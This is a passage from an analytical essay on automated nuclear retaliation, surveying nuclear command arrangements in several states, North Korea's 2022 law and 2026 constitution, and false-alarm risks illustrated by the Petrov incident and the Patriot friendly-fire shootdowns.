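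Khan thought launch on warning unlikely for Pakistan or India, because the distances are short and neither country could count on timely, accurate warning. He described three things Pakistan could do with its warheads in a crisis. It could leave them in storage under tight control, which is safest but exposes them to attack. It could disperse the parts and assemble them in the field on the Authority's orders, but a surprise attack might come before they were assembled. Or it could disperse complete weapons and give their commanders partial authority in advance. He considered the second option highly unlikely and thought the system could well move towards the third.

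Khan used "partial predelegation" to mean that commanders holding the weapons would follow standard procedures, with clear instructions for a breakdown in communications. Those instructions are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they let the officer decide or order him to fire after a set period of silence. The second would be automated retaliation by standing order. Pakistani officials insist that the Authority will keep central control of every weapon in all conditions of war.

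Pakistan's strategy also fits poorly with a preset trigger. Narang classes it as asymmetric escalation because Pakistan threatens nuclear use to stop an Indian invasion. In 2002 Khalid Kidwai, then head of the Strategic Plans Division, listed four things that could lead to nuclear use: the loss of territory, the destruction of Pakistan's forces, economic strangulation and domestic instability caused from outside. Khan says the list is deliberately imprecise so that India has to guess how far it can go. Sensors could not reliably measure economic strangulation, and a system that launched only after a nuclear explosion would not help stop a conventional invasion.

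After a cruise missile test in 2012, the Pakistani military's press office praised the National Command Authority's "fully automated Strategic Command and Control Support System". The office described the system's functions as monitoring the missile's flight and giving decision-makers a continuous picture of the situation. It did not mention launching without human orders, so the announcement is not evidence of automated retaliation.

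Since the May 2025 conflict, Pakistan has changed who commands its nuclear forces. A constitutional amendment that November created a chief of defence forces, and the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, holds the post. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) reports that this gives him full command over the Strategic Plans Division. The amendment also created a commander of the National Strategic Command. The prime minister appoints this commander from the army's generals on Munir's recommendation. General Aamer Raza took the post in July 2026. According to The Quint's *Pakistan military restructure puts nuclear command under tight control* (2026), Raza had never served in the Strategic Plans Division or the army's own nuclear command.

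Pakistan's parliament changed the National Command Authority's rules on 20 August 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Parliament passes Defence Forces Act* (2026). The National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* gives the army chief every role the old law gave the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, and makes the new commander a member of the Authority. Khan wrote that the 2010 law let the prime minister delegate powers to the chairman. If the delegation provision names the chairman, the army chief can now receive those powers instead.

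Commentators disagree about how much this changes. In the *Quint* article, two retired Indian major generals expect the army to bypass the civilian-led Authority and leave it only a right to be informed. An opinion article in *Asia Times* argues against such fears that control remains "assertive" and centralised, and that the prime minister still chairs the Authority. Both may be partly right, because the formal decision stays with the Authority while more of the people who would carry it out now answer to one officer. Pakistan's publicly known response to the strike near its command centres was therefore to reorganise its human chain of command. That is some evidence against the prediction for Pakistan, though a government that had installed an automated system might well keep it secret.

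### India

India has more reason to worry about China than about Pakistan. Its declared policy is assured retaliation and no first use of nuclear weapons. In January 2003 its cabinet committee on security announced that only the civilian leadership could authorise nuclear retaliation, and that it had approved alternate chains of command "for retaliatory nuclear strikes in all eventualities". India therefore announced early on a plan that relies on people to retaliate if its leaders are killed, though outsiders cannot check how well the alternate chains would work.

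India has since made its weapons harder to destroy and quicker to use, with missiles in sealed canisters and a small submarine force. The canisters protect missiles that have to travel by road or rail, but they also allow crews to keep a warhead mounted on a mobile missile. Su and colleagues report that some analysts therefore see them as a step towards launch on warning. India has also reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy long-range early-warning radars, though a country that plans to absorb the first strike may still want warning of it. Neither the canisters nor the radar negotiations show that India has decided to fire before enemy warheads land.

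Nothing in the public record shows India moving towards automated retaliation. The Indian discussion of AI that Su and colleagues describe is unofficial, and retired officers taking part in it have stressed human oversight. India has growing forces and alternate commanders, which fits the general idea that doubt leads states to act but does not support the specific idea that it leads them to automate retaliation.

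### Israel

Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so outsiders can only infer how it controls them. Analysts think its aircraft and land-based missiles could deliver nuclear warheads, and many suspect its German-built submarines can fire nuclear-armed cruise missiles. Israel's territory is so small that a few nuclear explosions could destroy its government and most of its bases, so it has a good reason to keep some weapons at sea.

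Narang argues that Israel long had a catalytic posture, in which it used nuclear signals to draw in American help, as he thinks it did in the 1973 war. He thinks it moved to assured retaliation around the end of the Cold War. An always-on automated retaliation system would have suited the earlier posture badly, since Israel wanted Washington to have time to act. Israel also seems to have little need for one now, because none of its declared enemies is known to have nuclear weapons. No public source establishes that Israel has automated retaliation, but its secrecy is so strict that this is very weak evidence that it doesn't.

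### Britain and France

Britain and France rely mainly on submarines to ensure that their nuclear forces could survive an attack, and each keeps at least one at sea. According to Su and colleagues, a committee of Britain's House of Lords acknowledged in 2023 that AI might threaten such forces. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that, even though British submarines have to pass through known narrow waters, tracking them would take so many sensors that navies would first need advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as AI.

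Decapitation remains a concern even when a state's weapons are safe from attack, particularly for Britain, where one attack on London could kill most of the government. Britain relies on the prime minister's letters of last resort. A letter that orders retaliation would be automated retaliation by standing order, so Britain, a democracy with one of the most survivable small forces, may have the arrangement the hypothesis predicts for insecure states. This makes sense if the insecurity that matters is about command. Britain's version is also relatively safe, because a submarine captain has time to investigate.

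If the French president dies, the constitution passes the office's functions to the president of the Senate, although France's detailed nuclear arrangements are secret. Narang classes France's Cold War posture as asymmetric escalation because it threatened to use nuclear weapons early against a Soviet invasion. Such a threat depends on a president who can judge when to use the weapons, and France backed it with submarines and bombers under his authority.

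### China

For most of its nuclear history, China kept a small and vulnerable force, which should have made automation tempting. Yet it kept assertive control of its weapons, with warheads generally in storage. In *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010), Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros attributed China's long acceptance of vulnerability to its leaders' belief that a few weapons were enough to deter, and to politics that held back military planning. This suggests that a state's choice about automation can depend as much on what its leaders think deterrence requires as on how much of its arsenal an attack could destroy.

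China has begun to change course, with a larger arsenal, hundreds of new silos and early-warning satellites. The US government has cited the silos as evidence that China may be adopting launch on warning. Su and colleagues recount that in 2020 Yang Chengjun, a retired Chinese rocket force officer, said China could react within a few minutes and retaliate before enemy warheads landed. They also describe a radar network that can detect stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles.

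China's declared policy is still not to use nuclear weapons first, and analysts infer the move towards launch on warning from what China has built and from remarks like Yang's. Launching on warning would require keeping warheads mounted on missiles in peacetime, but China appears to keep few of its warheads deployed. China may therefore want to be able to launch early in a crisis without staying ready to do so at all times.

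AI may still have a place in that posture. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one, while American officials had the opposite priority. They thought this partly explained why China was investing in AI to help commanders recognise an attack quickly, and they feared that Chinese officers might trust such a system too much. This somewhat supports their prediction about risk, because a country that fears a disarming attack prefers a more sensitive alarm. But Su and colleagues found no direct link between AI and China's early-warning programme by 2025, and launching on warning would still leave the decision with China's leaders.

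### How far the cases support the hypothesis

None of the six states is known to have a machine that would launch its weapons or pass on the authority to do so. They relied on survivable weapons and on people, and those that became more worried mostly made their forces more ready to fire. This fits a broad version of the hypothesis, that insecure states accept more danger of some kind. China may accept a greater risk of false alarms, India a greater risk of accidents with mounted warheads, and Pakistan more officers able to fire in a war. These cases provide little support for the narrower claim that insecurity leads to automated retaliation.

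The lack of known automated systems in Pakistan, India and China does not refute the idea that insecurity makes states more likely to automate retaliation. Suppose each insecure state had a one in four chance of automating. If all three count as insecure, there would still be about a 42 per cent chance that none of them would do so. Secrecy weakens the evidence further. The Soviet Union hid Perimeter from its main enemy, and a similar system in Pakistan or Israel might leave few signs that outsiders could recognise.

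Nobody can measure a government's private confidence in its second strike. If an analyst infers insecurity from the decision to automate, citing that same decision as evidence that insecurity causes automation would be circular. A fair test would have to judge confidence from something else, such as how a state stores its warheads, what its officials write about decapitation, or how well its weapons would survive an attack.

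The cases suggest that automation should appeal most to a leader whose weapons have a reasonable chance of surviving, whose own death could prevent their use, and who trusts neither a successor nor his officers with the authority to fire. Britain trusts its submarine captains to carry out a dead prime minister's orders, and Pakistan's army is used to running the nuclear programme. Kim has more reason than these governments to distrust a successor or his officers, so North Korea is the most informative case.

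## What North Korea has adopted

North Korea is the only state with a small arsenal known to have put "automatic" nuclear retaliation into law. A law it passed in September 2022 orders an immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the system through which Kim commands his nuclear forces. The published constitution allows Kim to delegate authority over nuclear weapons to a command body but does not order such a strike, although several news outlets reported in May 2026 that North Korea had added this order. Neither text shows whether North Korea has built a machine to launch the strike, given its officers standing orders, or done nothing beyond announcing the policy.

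### The laws of 2013 and 2022

North Korea's parliament, the Supreme People's Assembly, passed its first nuclear law in April 2013, two months after the country's third nuclear test. Under Article 4, translated in *DPRK’S NC3 SYSTEM* (Cheon 2019), North Korea could use nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed attacker only on the final order of the supreme commander, Kim Jong Un. Cheon, a South Korean army officer at the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, found no official document that gave anyone else this authority in an emergency. On paper, North Korea could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons if Kim had been killed before giving the order.

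The 2022 law replaced the earlier one and addressed this gap. Lee Sangkyu, who works at the same institute as Cheon and made the highest warhead estimate cited earlier, explains Article 3 of the law in *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN). Article 3 first gives Kim sole command, this time as president of State Affairs, his main state office. It then creates a "state nuclear forces command organisation" to assist him. Its last clause is the one on automatic retaliation.

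North Korea's nuclear law orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack has "placed in danger" the system for commanding the nuclear forces, according to the English version issued by KCNA, the state news agency, and quoted in *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through in new N.Korea nuclear law* (Smith, 2022). *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) adds that the strike is to follow an "operation plan decided in advance".

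Kim can approve the plan while he is alive and in contact, which reconciles the automatic strike with his sole command. Because the plan is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it requires officers to fire once the condition is met, which would be automated retaliation by standing order, or leaves the judgement to a deputy, which would be predelegation.

Analysts also disagree about the command organisation. Lee expects it to weigh the political, economic and military consequences of nuclear use, and thinks its members might come from the party leadership, the State Affairs Commission and the armed forces. Jun Bong-geun, a professor at the Korean National Diplomatic Academy, argues in APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* that its role will be nominal because one man still commands. The dispute has mattered more since 2026 because this appears to be the body Kim may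 now delegate to.

### The 2023 and 2026 constitutions

The 2023 constitution was less specific about nuclear command than the 2022 law. Article 103 made the chairman of the State Affairs Commission (another translation of Kim's title) commander of all the armed forces but did not mention nuclear forces separately, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026).

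Parliament amended the constitution on 23 March 2026, but North Korea did not publish the new text until 10 November, when the official website Naenara posted it in full (Reddy 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Most of the analysis relies on a copy that South Korea's unification ministry released on 5 May. The two versions agree, according to Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*.

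Article 89 of the constitution now covers nuclear command. As translated in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, it gives the chairman command of the nuclear forces and states that he "may delegate" the power to use nuclear weapons to a state body set up for nuclear command, which leaves Kim free never to do so. The Institute for the Study of War writes in its main text that he "should" delegate, but its table of the old and new articles has "may".

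Some descriptions of Article 89 are narrower than its wording. 38 North, a Washington website that specialises in North Korea, describes it in *The Leader Gets a Strong Constitution* as an option to delegate authority for a counterstrike during a crisis. The translated sentence mentions neither a crisis nor a counterstrike, so it would also let Kim delegate authority in peacetime or for a first strike.

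Article 89 has no effect by itself if Kim dies before delegating, and the articles on the chairman's office, 86 to 91, contain no rule about who takes over. North Korea would then depend on the plan behind the 2022 clause, or on an order that Kim had signed and kept secret. Delegation could also fail if the members of the command body were with Kim during the attack, as many of Iran's leaders were with Khamenei.

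### The reports of May 2026

*North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (The News, 9 May 2026) reported that North Korea's constitution now required the armed forces to launch a nuclear strike if a foreign adversary assassinated Kim. It attributed this to a briefing two days earlier by South Korea's National Intelligence Service. Fox News carried a similar story.

The quotation in these reports does not come from the constitution, whose Article 3 is about citizenship. The News attributes it to "revised Article 3 of the nuclear policy law", and it is nearly identical to KCNA's English version of the 2022 clause. KCNA had "owing to an attack by hostile forces" where the 2026 reports have "by hostile forces' attacks". Two translators of the same Korean sentence could easily produce that difference.

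Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* shows how the two texts became confused. Its headline says a nuclear strike would be automatic if Kim dies, but the article cites Article 89, which only lets Kim delegate authority.

The intelligence service briefed a parliamentary committee behind closed doors, so the public knows of the briefing through lawmakers. *N. Korea dials down hostility toward Seoul in revised constitution* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the lawmaker Park Sun-won said the agency found much less hostility towards South Korea in the new text and saw a wish to "maintain the status quo". The article does not mention an automatic strike, but the agency may still have discussed nuclear command, since Bulin cites another newspaper's report that it did. An official could have explained Article 89 together with the 2022 clause,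 and a reporter could then have merged the two.

| Wording or claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Nuclear use only on the supreme commander's final order | 2013 law, Article 4 |
| A strike "automatically and immediately" if command is "placed in danger" | 2022 law, Article 3 |
| The chairman commands all the armed forces, with no separate mention of nuclear forces | 2023 constitution, Article 103 |
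| The chairman "may delegate" authority over nuclear use | 2026 constitution, Article 89 |
| The constitution requires a nuclear strike if Kim is killed | News reports of May 2026, but not the constitution |

Parliament may also have amended the 2022 law in March, as the word "revised" suggests, but the important phrases would still date from 2022. The News was wrong to present the automatic strike as a change made after Khamenei's death, because North Korea had adopted it more than three years before the war with Iran. Only the power to delegate could be a response to that war, and parliament approved it just over three weeks after the first strikes.

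### The threat to Kim

South Korea has openly prepared to attack North Korea's missiles and leaders. Its pre-emption plan, Kill Chain, calls for strikes on the North's missiles, and possibly its senior leadership, if a North Korean attack appears imminent. According to Smith, President Yoon Suk-yeol, who took office in May 2022, gave the plan new emphasis and spent heavily on the weapons it needed, including F-35A stealth fighters and submarine-launched missiles. A second plan, Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation, calls for strikes on the North's leadership and main military facilities in response to a North Korean attack. Missile defence is the third part of what South Korea calls its three-pillar system.

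Kim cited Kill Chain and the related plans by name in his speech on the 2022 law and said they justified his nuclear programme. Lee thinks the automatic clause was meant to deter the punishment plan in particular. But South Korea would carry out that plan only after the North had attacked, possibly with nuclear weapons. Kill Chain poses a more immediate problem for Kim, because South Korea could use it to kill him before he had used any of his warheads.

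He also had reason to fear the United States. Davenport writes that American and South Korean forces have simulated decapitation strikes in joint exercises. During the tensions of 2017, the Trump administration denied intending a limited strike on Kim but privately reviewed its plans to kill him, according to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward that Smith cites. Both allies say they do not seek to change the North's government by force.

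Two events in early 2026 made the danger more concrete. American forces seized Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, and the attack on Iran killed Khamenei on its first day. The historian Andrei Lankov, who teaches in Seoul, told The News that Iran was "the wake-up call" and that North Korea's leaders must now be terrified. South Korean intelligence said that North Korea had sent Iran no weapons and published no condolences for Khamenei, apparently to keep better relations with Washington possible (Reuters, 2026). This restraint is compatible with fear but does not confirm Lankov's reading.

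Maduro's case raises a problem that Khamenei's did not, because captors might force a living leader to order his troops to stand down. A rule that took effect only on Kim's death would not cover his capture. The 2022 clause could, because it applies when the command system is in danger. The officers would still have to know that Kim was a prisoner and decide to ignore his orders.

### What "placed in danger" could include

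The clause sets a low threshold: an attack need only place the command-and-control system in danger, not kill Kim, destroy his headquarters or cut his communications. A bomb that hit a command bunker but hurt no one inside would arguably meet it. Jamming a radio network or a cyberattack on the general staff's computers might also meet it, if North Korea counted these as attacks. By contrast, the Soviet Perimeter system, by most accounts, checked for nuclear explosions as well as a loss of contact with Moscow.

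The clause also does not require the attacker to have used nuclear weapons. South Korea has none, so any attack it made on Kim would be conventional, and a clause triggered only by a nuclear attack could not deter it. North Korea may therefore have wanted a conventional attack to be enough to trigger the clause. The strike it calls "retaliation" could then be the first use of nuclear weapons in the war.

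Other parts of the 2022 law allow nuclear use even earlier. One allows it when North Korea judges that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is "on the horizon", and another when it needs to take the initiative in a war. Jun counts five cases in all and thinks they include almost any crisis, perhaps even one with domestic political or economic causes. The law also lets North Korea strike pre-emptively if it detects an imminent attack of any kind on its leadership or nuclear command, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*.

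These broader conditions permit Kim to use nuclear weapons but do not require him to. The automatic clause makes a strike mandatory, but only "owing to an attack", so as written, an attack must already have begun. A South Korean fighter that flew towards Pyongyang and turned back might meet a condition for pre-emption without triggering the automatic strike.

The clause also doesn't say who or what decides whether the danger is real. The secret operation plan may contain a much stricter test, such as an hour of silence from Kim's headquarters together with reports of explosions in Pyongyang. It may also limit the response. Lee describes the targets as hostile forces, including the place the attack came from and the enemy's command centre, but the number of weapons is unknown. Outsiders have only the loose public wording, so American and South Korean planners cannot tell which conventional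 strikes would be safe. That uncertainty may deter an attack, but it also creates dangers once a crisis has begun.

North Korea's communications could make the problem worse. Cheon thought that if the army already used underground fibre-optic cables for its conventional forces, it would be natural for the nuclear forces to share them. An enemy that cut a cable to stop artillery orders might then also cut off a missile base. But he also thought North Korea had probably built a separate nuclear network to prevent unauthorised use and withstand electronic attack.

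### Warning, communications and exercises

Lee describes North Korea's early warning as weak. He compares the country with Pakistan, where a committee makes nuclear decisions and poor warning may limit the usefulness of an American-style command centre. Without good sensors, North Korea might not learn that its command system was in danger until bombs landed or telephone lines went dead. An automatic rule would probably have to rely on those signs.

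Most of what outsiders know about North Korean military communications comes from defectors. Former officers told South Korean researchers that the general staff and corps headquarters used computers for command, but lower units did not. The army communicated mainly by telephone, but also by radio and courier, and used ordinary cable more than fibre. The officers had never taken part in an exercise with an automated command system. Cheon reported this in 2019, when some of the information was probably already old, so North Korea may have improved its equipment since.

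Buried cables are hard to jam or intercept, but a missile truck loses the connection when it drives away from its base. It then needs radio, a courier or orders it already holds. Submarines have the same problem. Cheon suggested that Kim could solve this by setting a target and a time of attack before a vessel left, although he would then find it very hard to cancel the mission. Such a standing order could be used for retaliation or a first strike, and would require nothing more advanced than a clock.

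Storing warheads apart from missiles also makes an immediate strike harder. Cheon cites the researcher Lee Yun-gul, who believed that the party's Central Military Commission kept the warheads in peacetime. After Kim decided to use one, a special unit would collect it, drive it to a missile base and mount it, and Kim would then give a final order to launch. Cheon found this plausible because it would prevent any one commander from controlling both a warhead and a missile. He also noted that the convoys could have accidents or be ambushed.

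If North Korea still works this way, no computer could launch a nuclear missile minutes after a surprise attack. Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has no deployed warheads, which fits this account. Yet Jun points out that the 2022 law requires the nuclear forces to be ready to launch on order "in any conditions and circumstances". Either the storage arrangements have changed or the law describes a goal. Kim could also order warheads to be mounted as a crisis developed, which would make an automatic strike feasible when an attack seemed most likely.

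North Korea has practised parts of this process for years. In March 2017 its news agency reported that a missile exercise had tested the procedures for handling warheads and the speed of the units. Han writes that North Korea now regularly simulates tactical nuclear strikes on airbases, ports and command posts in South Korea, and that these exercises show advanced skill in authenticating orders and handling weapons in wartime.

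North Korea has also used the word "automated" in a narrower sense. When it set up its Strategic Forces Command in 2014, it claimed to have automated its missile launch systems and unified their command in order to carry out Kim's orders quickly. This kind of automation can shorten the time between an order and a launch, but it doesn't remove the need for an order.

Kim told the party congress in February 2026 to develop artificial intelligence for national defence, according to the Institute for the Study of War. That could mean drones, intelligence analysis or many other things, and it is not evidence that software has any role in a nuclear launch. No public account identifies a North Korean device that detects an attack and then either launches missiles or releases the authority to launch them. Cheon warned that North Korea would hide its nuclear command system for fear of attack, so such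 a device could exist without being publicly known.

### Competing readings

Lee thinks the 2022 clause probably refers to an automated system like the Soviet Union's Perimeter, and that North Korea will try to build one in the long term if its technology allows. He rejects the idea that Kim would delegate authority, calling it an excessive interpretation of the clause. That objection is weaker now because the 2026 constitution, adopted after he wrote, explicitly gives Kim the power to delegate. He may still be right that an automated system is a long-term aim, but he bases this on an analogy to the Soviet Union, not on evidence that North Korea is building one.

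Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Smith in 2022 that a technical dead hand seemed unlikely for the time being. He expected people to carry out the plan instead. For example, a senior party official might confirm that Kim had been killed in a war, which would release the nuclear weapons. This example leaves open whether the official could then decide not to strike.

Panda's official would be close to the top of the regime. Giving missile commanders the authority to fire would go much further, and Kim has good reason to avoid it. Cheon thought Kim did not fully trust his commanders, most of whom he had appointed after removing his father's men. The South Korean analyst Ham Hyeong-pil suggested in 2009 that North Korea might delegate authority once it had enough warheads and felt threatened by a first strike, but not in peacetime. Article 89 would permit that kind of temporary delegation,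 although it names a central body, not missile unit commanders.

38 North doubts that anything changed in 2026. It thinks it highly probable that Article 89 only made public, in broad terms, what North Korea had long planned to do in a war or after a decapitation strike. In its view, the 2022 law already devolved authority. The clause that Smith and Davenport quote does not mention delegation, so whether it did depends on what the "operation plan decided in advance" contains. But 38 North's reading explains why a constitution that incorporated several years of amendments would include the provision, without assuming that Kim reorganised his nuclear command in the three weeks after Khamenei's death.

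The Institute for the Study of War thinks North Korea is starting to decentralise its nuclear command. It argues that the country is spreading its nuclear weapons among more kinds of launchers, and that units hiding in remote areas might lose contact with the capital. Kim may have concluded that if he kept sole authority, an enemy could prevent retaliation with a single strike. The institute calls the option to delegate a necessary but probably insufficient step, and says it is unclear whether Kim would use it. This account of his motives is convincing, but the only evidence so far of a new command structure is one sentence in the constitution.

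Some of these readings are compatible. North Korea could have used Article 89 to publish an old plan for delegating launch authority while its engineers work on an automated system for later use. Evidence about equipment and training would help show which readings are correct.

| Reading | What would support it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| A machine like Perimeter | Sensors connected to a protected launch centre, or tests of a rocket that relays launch orders | No sign of either |
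| Predelegation to missile commanders | Units that hold mounted warheads and valid codes, or drills in which they fire after losing contact | Units practise authenticating orders, but outsiders do not know who holds the codes |
| Publication of older plans | Earlier documents or defectors describing the same arrangement, and no change in drills after March 2026 | The 2022 law refers to a plan decided in advance |
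| A more decentralised command | Backup headquarters, and a command body that runs drills without Kim | The body exists in law, but its members and location are not public |

Some of this evidence would be easy to misread. A North Korean test like the Soviet test of 1984 might look like two ordinary missile launches on the same day. Seismometers would be weak evidence of an automated system, because they have other uses in a country that tests nuclear weapons.

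North Korea also has a reason to leave the matter vague. It wants its enemies to believe that killing Kim would not save them, and a published law may be enough to convince them. Davenport notes that the parliament is largely symbolic and that its laws are unlikely to stop Kim from changing policy. He could ignore the automatic clause while alive, or could have announced it without any plan to carry it out. After his death, a strike would depend on what he had told his officers and whether they obeyed. A drill that simulated Kim's death and had the command body order a mock launch would reveal more than another constitutional amendment, though North Korea could stage that too.

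## False triggers and mistaken launches

A false trigger occurs when automated retaliation activates without an attack of the intended kind. Unless someone stops it, it leads to a mistaken launch, which the other side would probably answer with its own weapons. North Korea's automatic strike, whether it relied on officers or a machine, would depend on signals such as explosions in Pyongyang or silence from Kim's headquarters, which can appear without the attack Kim had in mind. The most direct argument against automation is that false triggers would be common even with good equipment, because real attacks are rare.

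### Why a good detector is usually wrong

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disarming attack on any day of a crisis is 1 in 10,000, and that a sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 of the days without one. Over a million such days, the sensor would detect 99 of about 100 attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so about 9 per cent of alarms would be genuine.

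Better detection would hardly change this. Even if a sensor never missed an attack, only about 9 per cent of its alarms would be correct, because false alarms would still outnumber attacks ten to one. A second sensor helps if the system reacts only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days. But they may share a power supply, software or a source of interference. If shared faults cause both to raise a false alarm once in 2,000 days, the second sensor removes only half of the false alarms.

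| Illustrative system | Genuine alarms per million crisis days | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors with shared causes of error | 98 | 500 | 16% |

An alarm that is right 9 per cent of the time is still useful to an officer, who can look for more evidence, but it is a very poor reason to launch. In a 30-day crisis, the single sensor would have about a 3 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm, ten times the chance of a real attack.

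The example assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance of attack, but nobody knows the true figure. If it were 1 in 100 on a particular day, the same alarm would be genuine about 91 per cent of the time. A leader who has just read an intercepted attack order has good reason to take an alarm more seriously. A fixed trigger can't adjust for such evidence unless its designers anticipated it.

### Why small states face a worse version

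The Soviet Union had both satellites and radar, and by Korobushin's figures its officers had about 16 minutes after a satellite alarm to see whether radar would confirm it. A state with a small arsenal may have no satellites and only a few radars. If its enemy is a neighbor, it may also have no time to wait for confirmation. A Pakistani adviser complained of having 30 to 45 seconds to identify an Indian missile, which is too short for almost any second check.

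Low false-alarm rates are also hard to verify by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a sensor raises a false alarm no more than once in 1,000 days, engineers would have to run it for about 3,000 days, or eight years, without one. The same test would take about 8,200 years to show that two sensors raise false alarms together no more than once in a million days. Engineers can instead test each part and calculate the combined rate, but they have to assume how strongly the errors are linked. The large nuclear powers have decades of records from many sensors, but a new nuclear state has a much shorter record, and little of it comes from crises, when the system would matter most.

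Automated retaliation systems in states with small arsenals could also mistake conventional war or ordinary breakdowns for a nuclear attack. A conventional strike on an army headquarters can register on seismometers and cut telephone lines, and so can an earthquake. A power failure can cut off the capital without any explosion, so where electricity is unreliable, lost communications are weak evidence of an attack. A state that fears losing all its weapons at once still has a reason to set a low threshold for triggering the system, which produces more false alarms.

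### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was working a 12-hour shift at Serpukhov-15, a secret command centre near Moscow. Computers there searched satellite data for launches from American missile fields. This was meant to give Soviet leaders a few more minutes to decide how to react (Korducki, 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). Relations with the United States were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, according to the US National Park Service's biography of Petrov.

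The computer reported a missile launch, then four more. A siren sounded, and a red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". Horowitz and colleagues write that the system rated its confidence in the alarm as "highest". Petrov had a direct line to his commanders, but he later recalled that he couldn't move and felt as if he were sitting on a hot frying pan, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017).

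Petrov doubted the warning partly because his training had taught him to expect an enormous American attack, intended to overwhelm the Soviet Union at once. "You can do little damage with just five missiles," he remembered thinking, as quoted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013). He also didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was fairly new. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar, which he considered more reliable, showed nothing unusual, although it would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. He put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned.

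He was right. The satellite had registered sunlight reflecting off cloud tops as missile launches, and engineers later changed the software to filter out such reports.

The system's "highest" confidence meant that the signal closely matched what it was built to detect. Petrov also judged the warning against his idea of how a real war would begin, which the computer could not do. A machine that launched on a high-confidence satellite warning would have started a nuclear war that night, but one that required nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, as Perimeter did, would not have reacted. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence against early triggers than against late ones.

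The Petrov incident was also further from a launch than its fame suggests. Petrov could not fire anything, and Podvig doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on warning alone. But the outcome depended partly on Petrov's temperament. The arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis told an interviewer that under the protocols Petrov "should absolutely have reported" an attack, and an officer who thought the odds of a real attack were even might easily have done so.

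Petrov's best argument for doubting the warning was that five missiles were an absurd way to start a war against a country with thousands of warheads. That argument would not help an officer in a state with a few dozen warheads and one leader who can order their use, because five missiles could be the whole attack.

### Why a human in the chain may not be a check

Partial automation is supposed to keep someone like Petrov judging the sensor warnings before any launch, but automation bias may lead that person to accept the machine's answer without checking it. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how this can happen.

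A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when an American Patriot battery's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The crew's equipment sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without warning in the cockpit. The Patriot crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both British airmen.

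The crew could not use the missing reply as a separate check, because the computer had already used it to classify the aircraft as hostile. They also could not easily find out what other units knew, since some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The inquiry criticised the computer's criteria too, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world when they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. This resembles the base-rate problem, because the system checked whether an object matched a threat without taking enough account of how likely that threat was to be there. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had included little about false alarms.

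A Patriot unit later mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down too, killing the pilot. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war, two of them against friendly aircraft. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified targets, but developers had not fully corrected the problem and crews had received little information about it. Hawley warns against blaming people too much for doing what they had learned to do. He later wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense).

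Mistakes of this kind still happen. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. The incident alone doesn't show what part automation played.

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of the machine from the confusion of war. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Linda Skitka describes a study in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that signaled when to act. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On six occasions the aid gave no signal for an event that required a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while those without it missed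 0.18. On another six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

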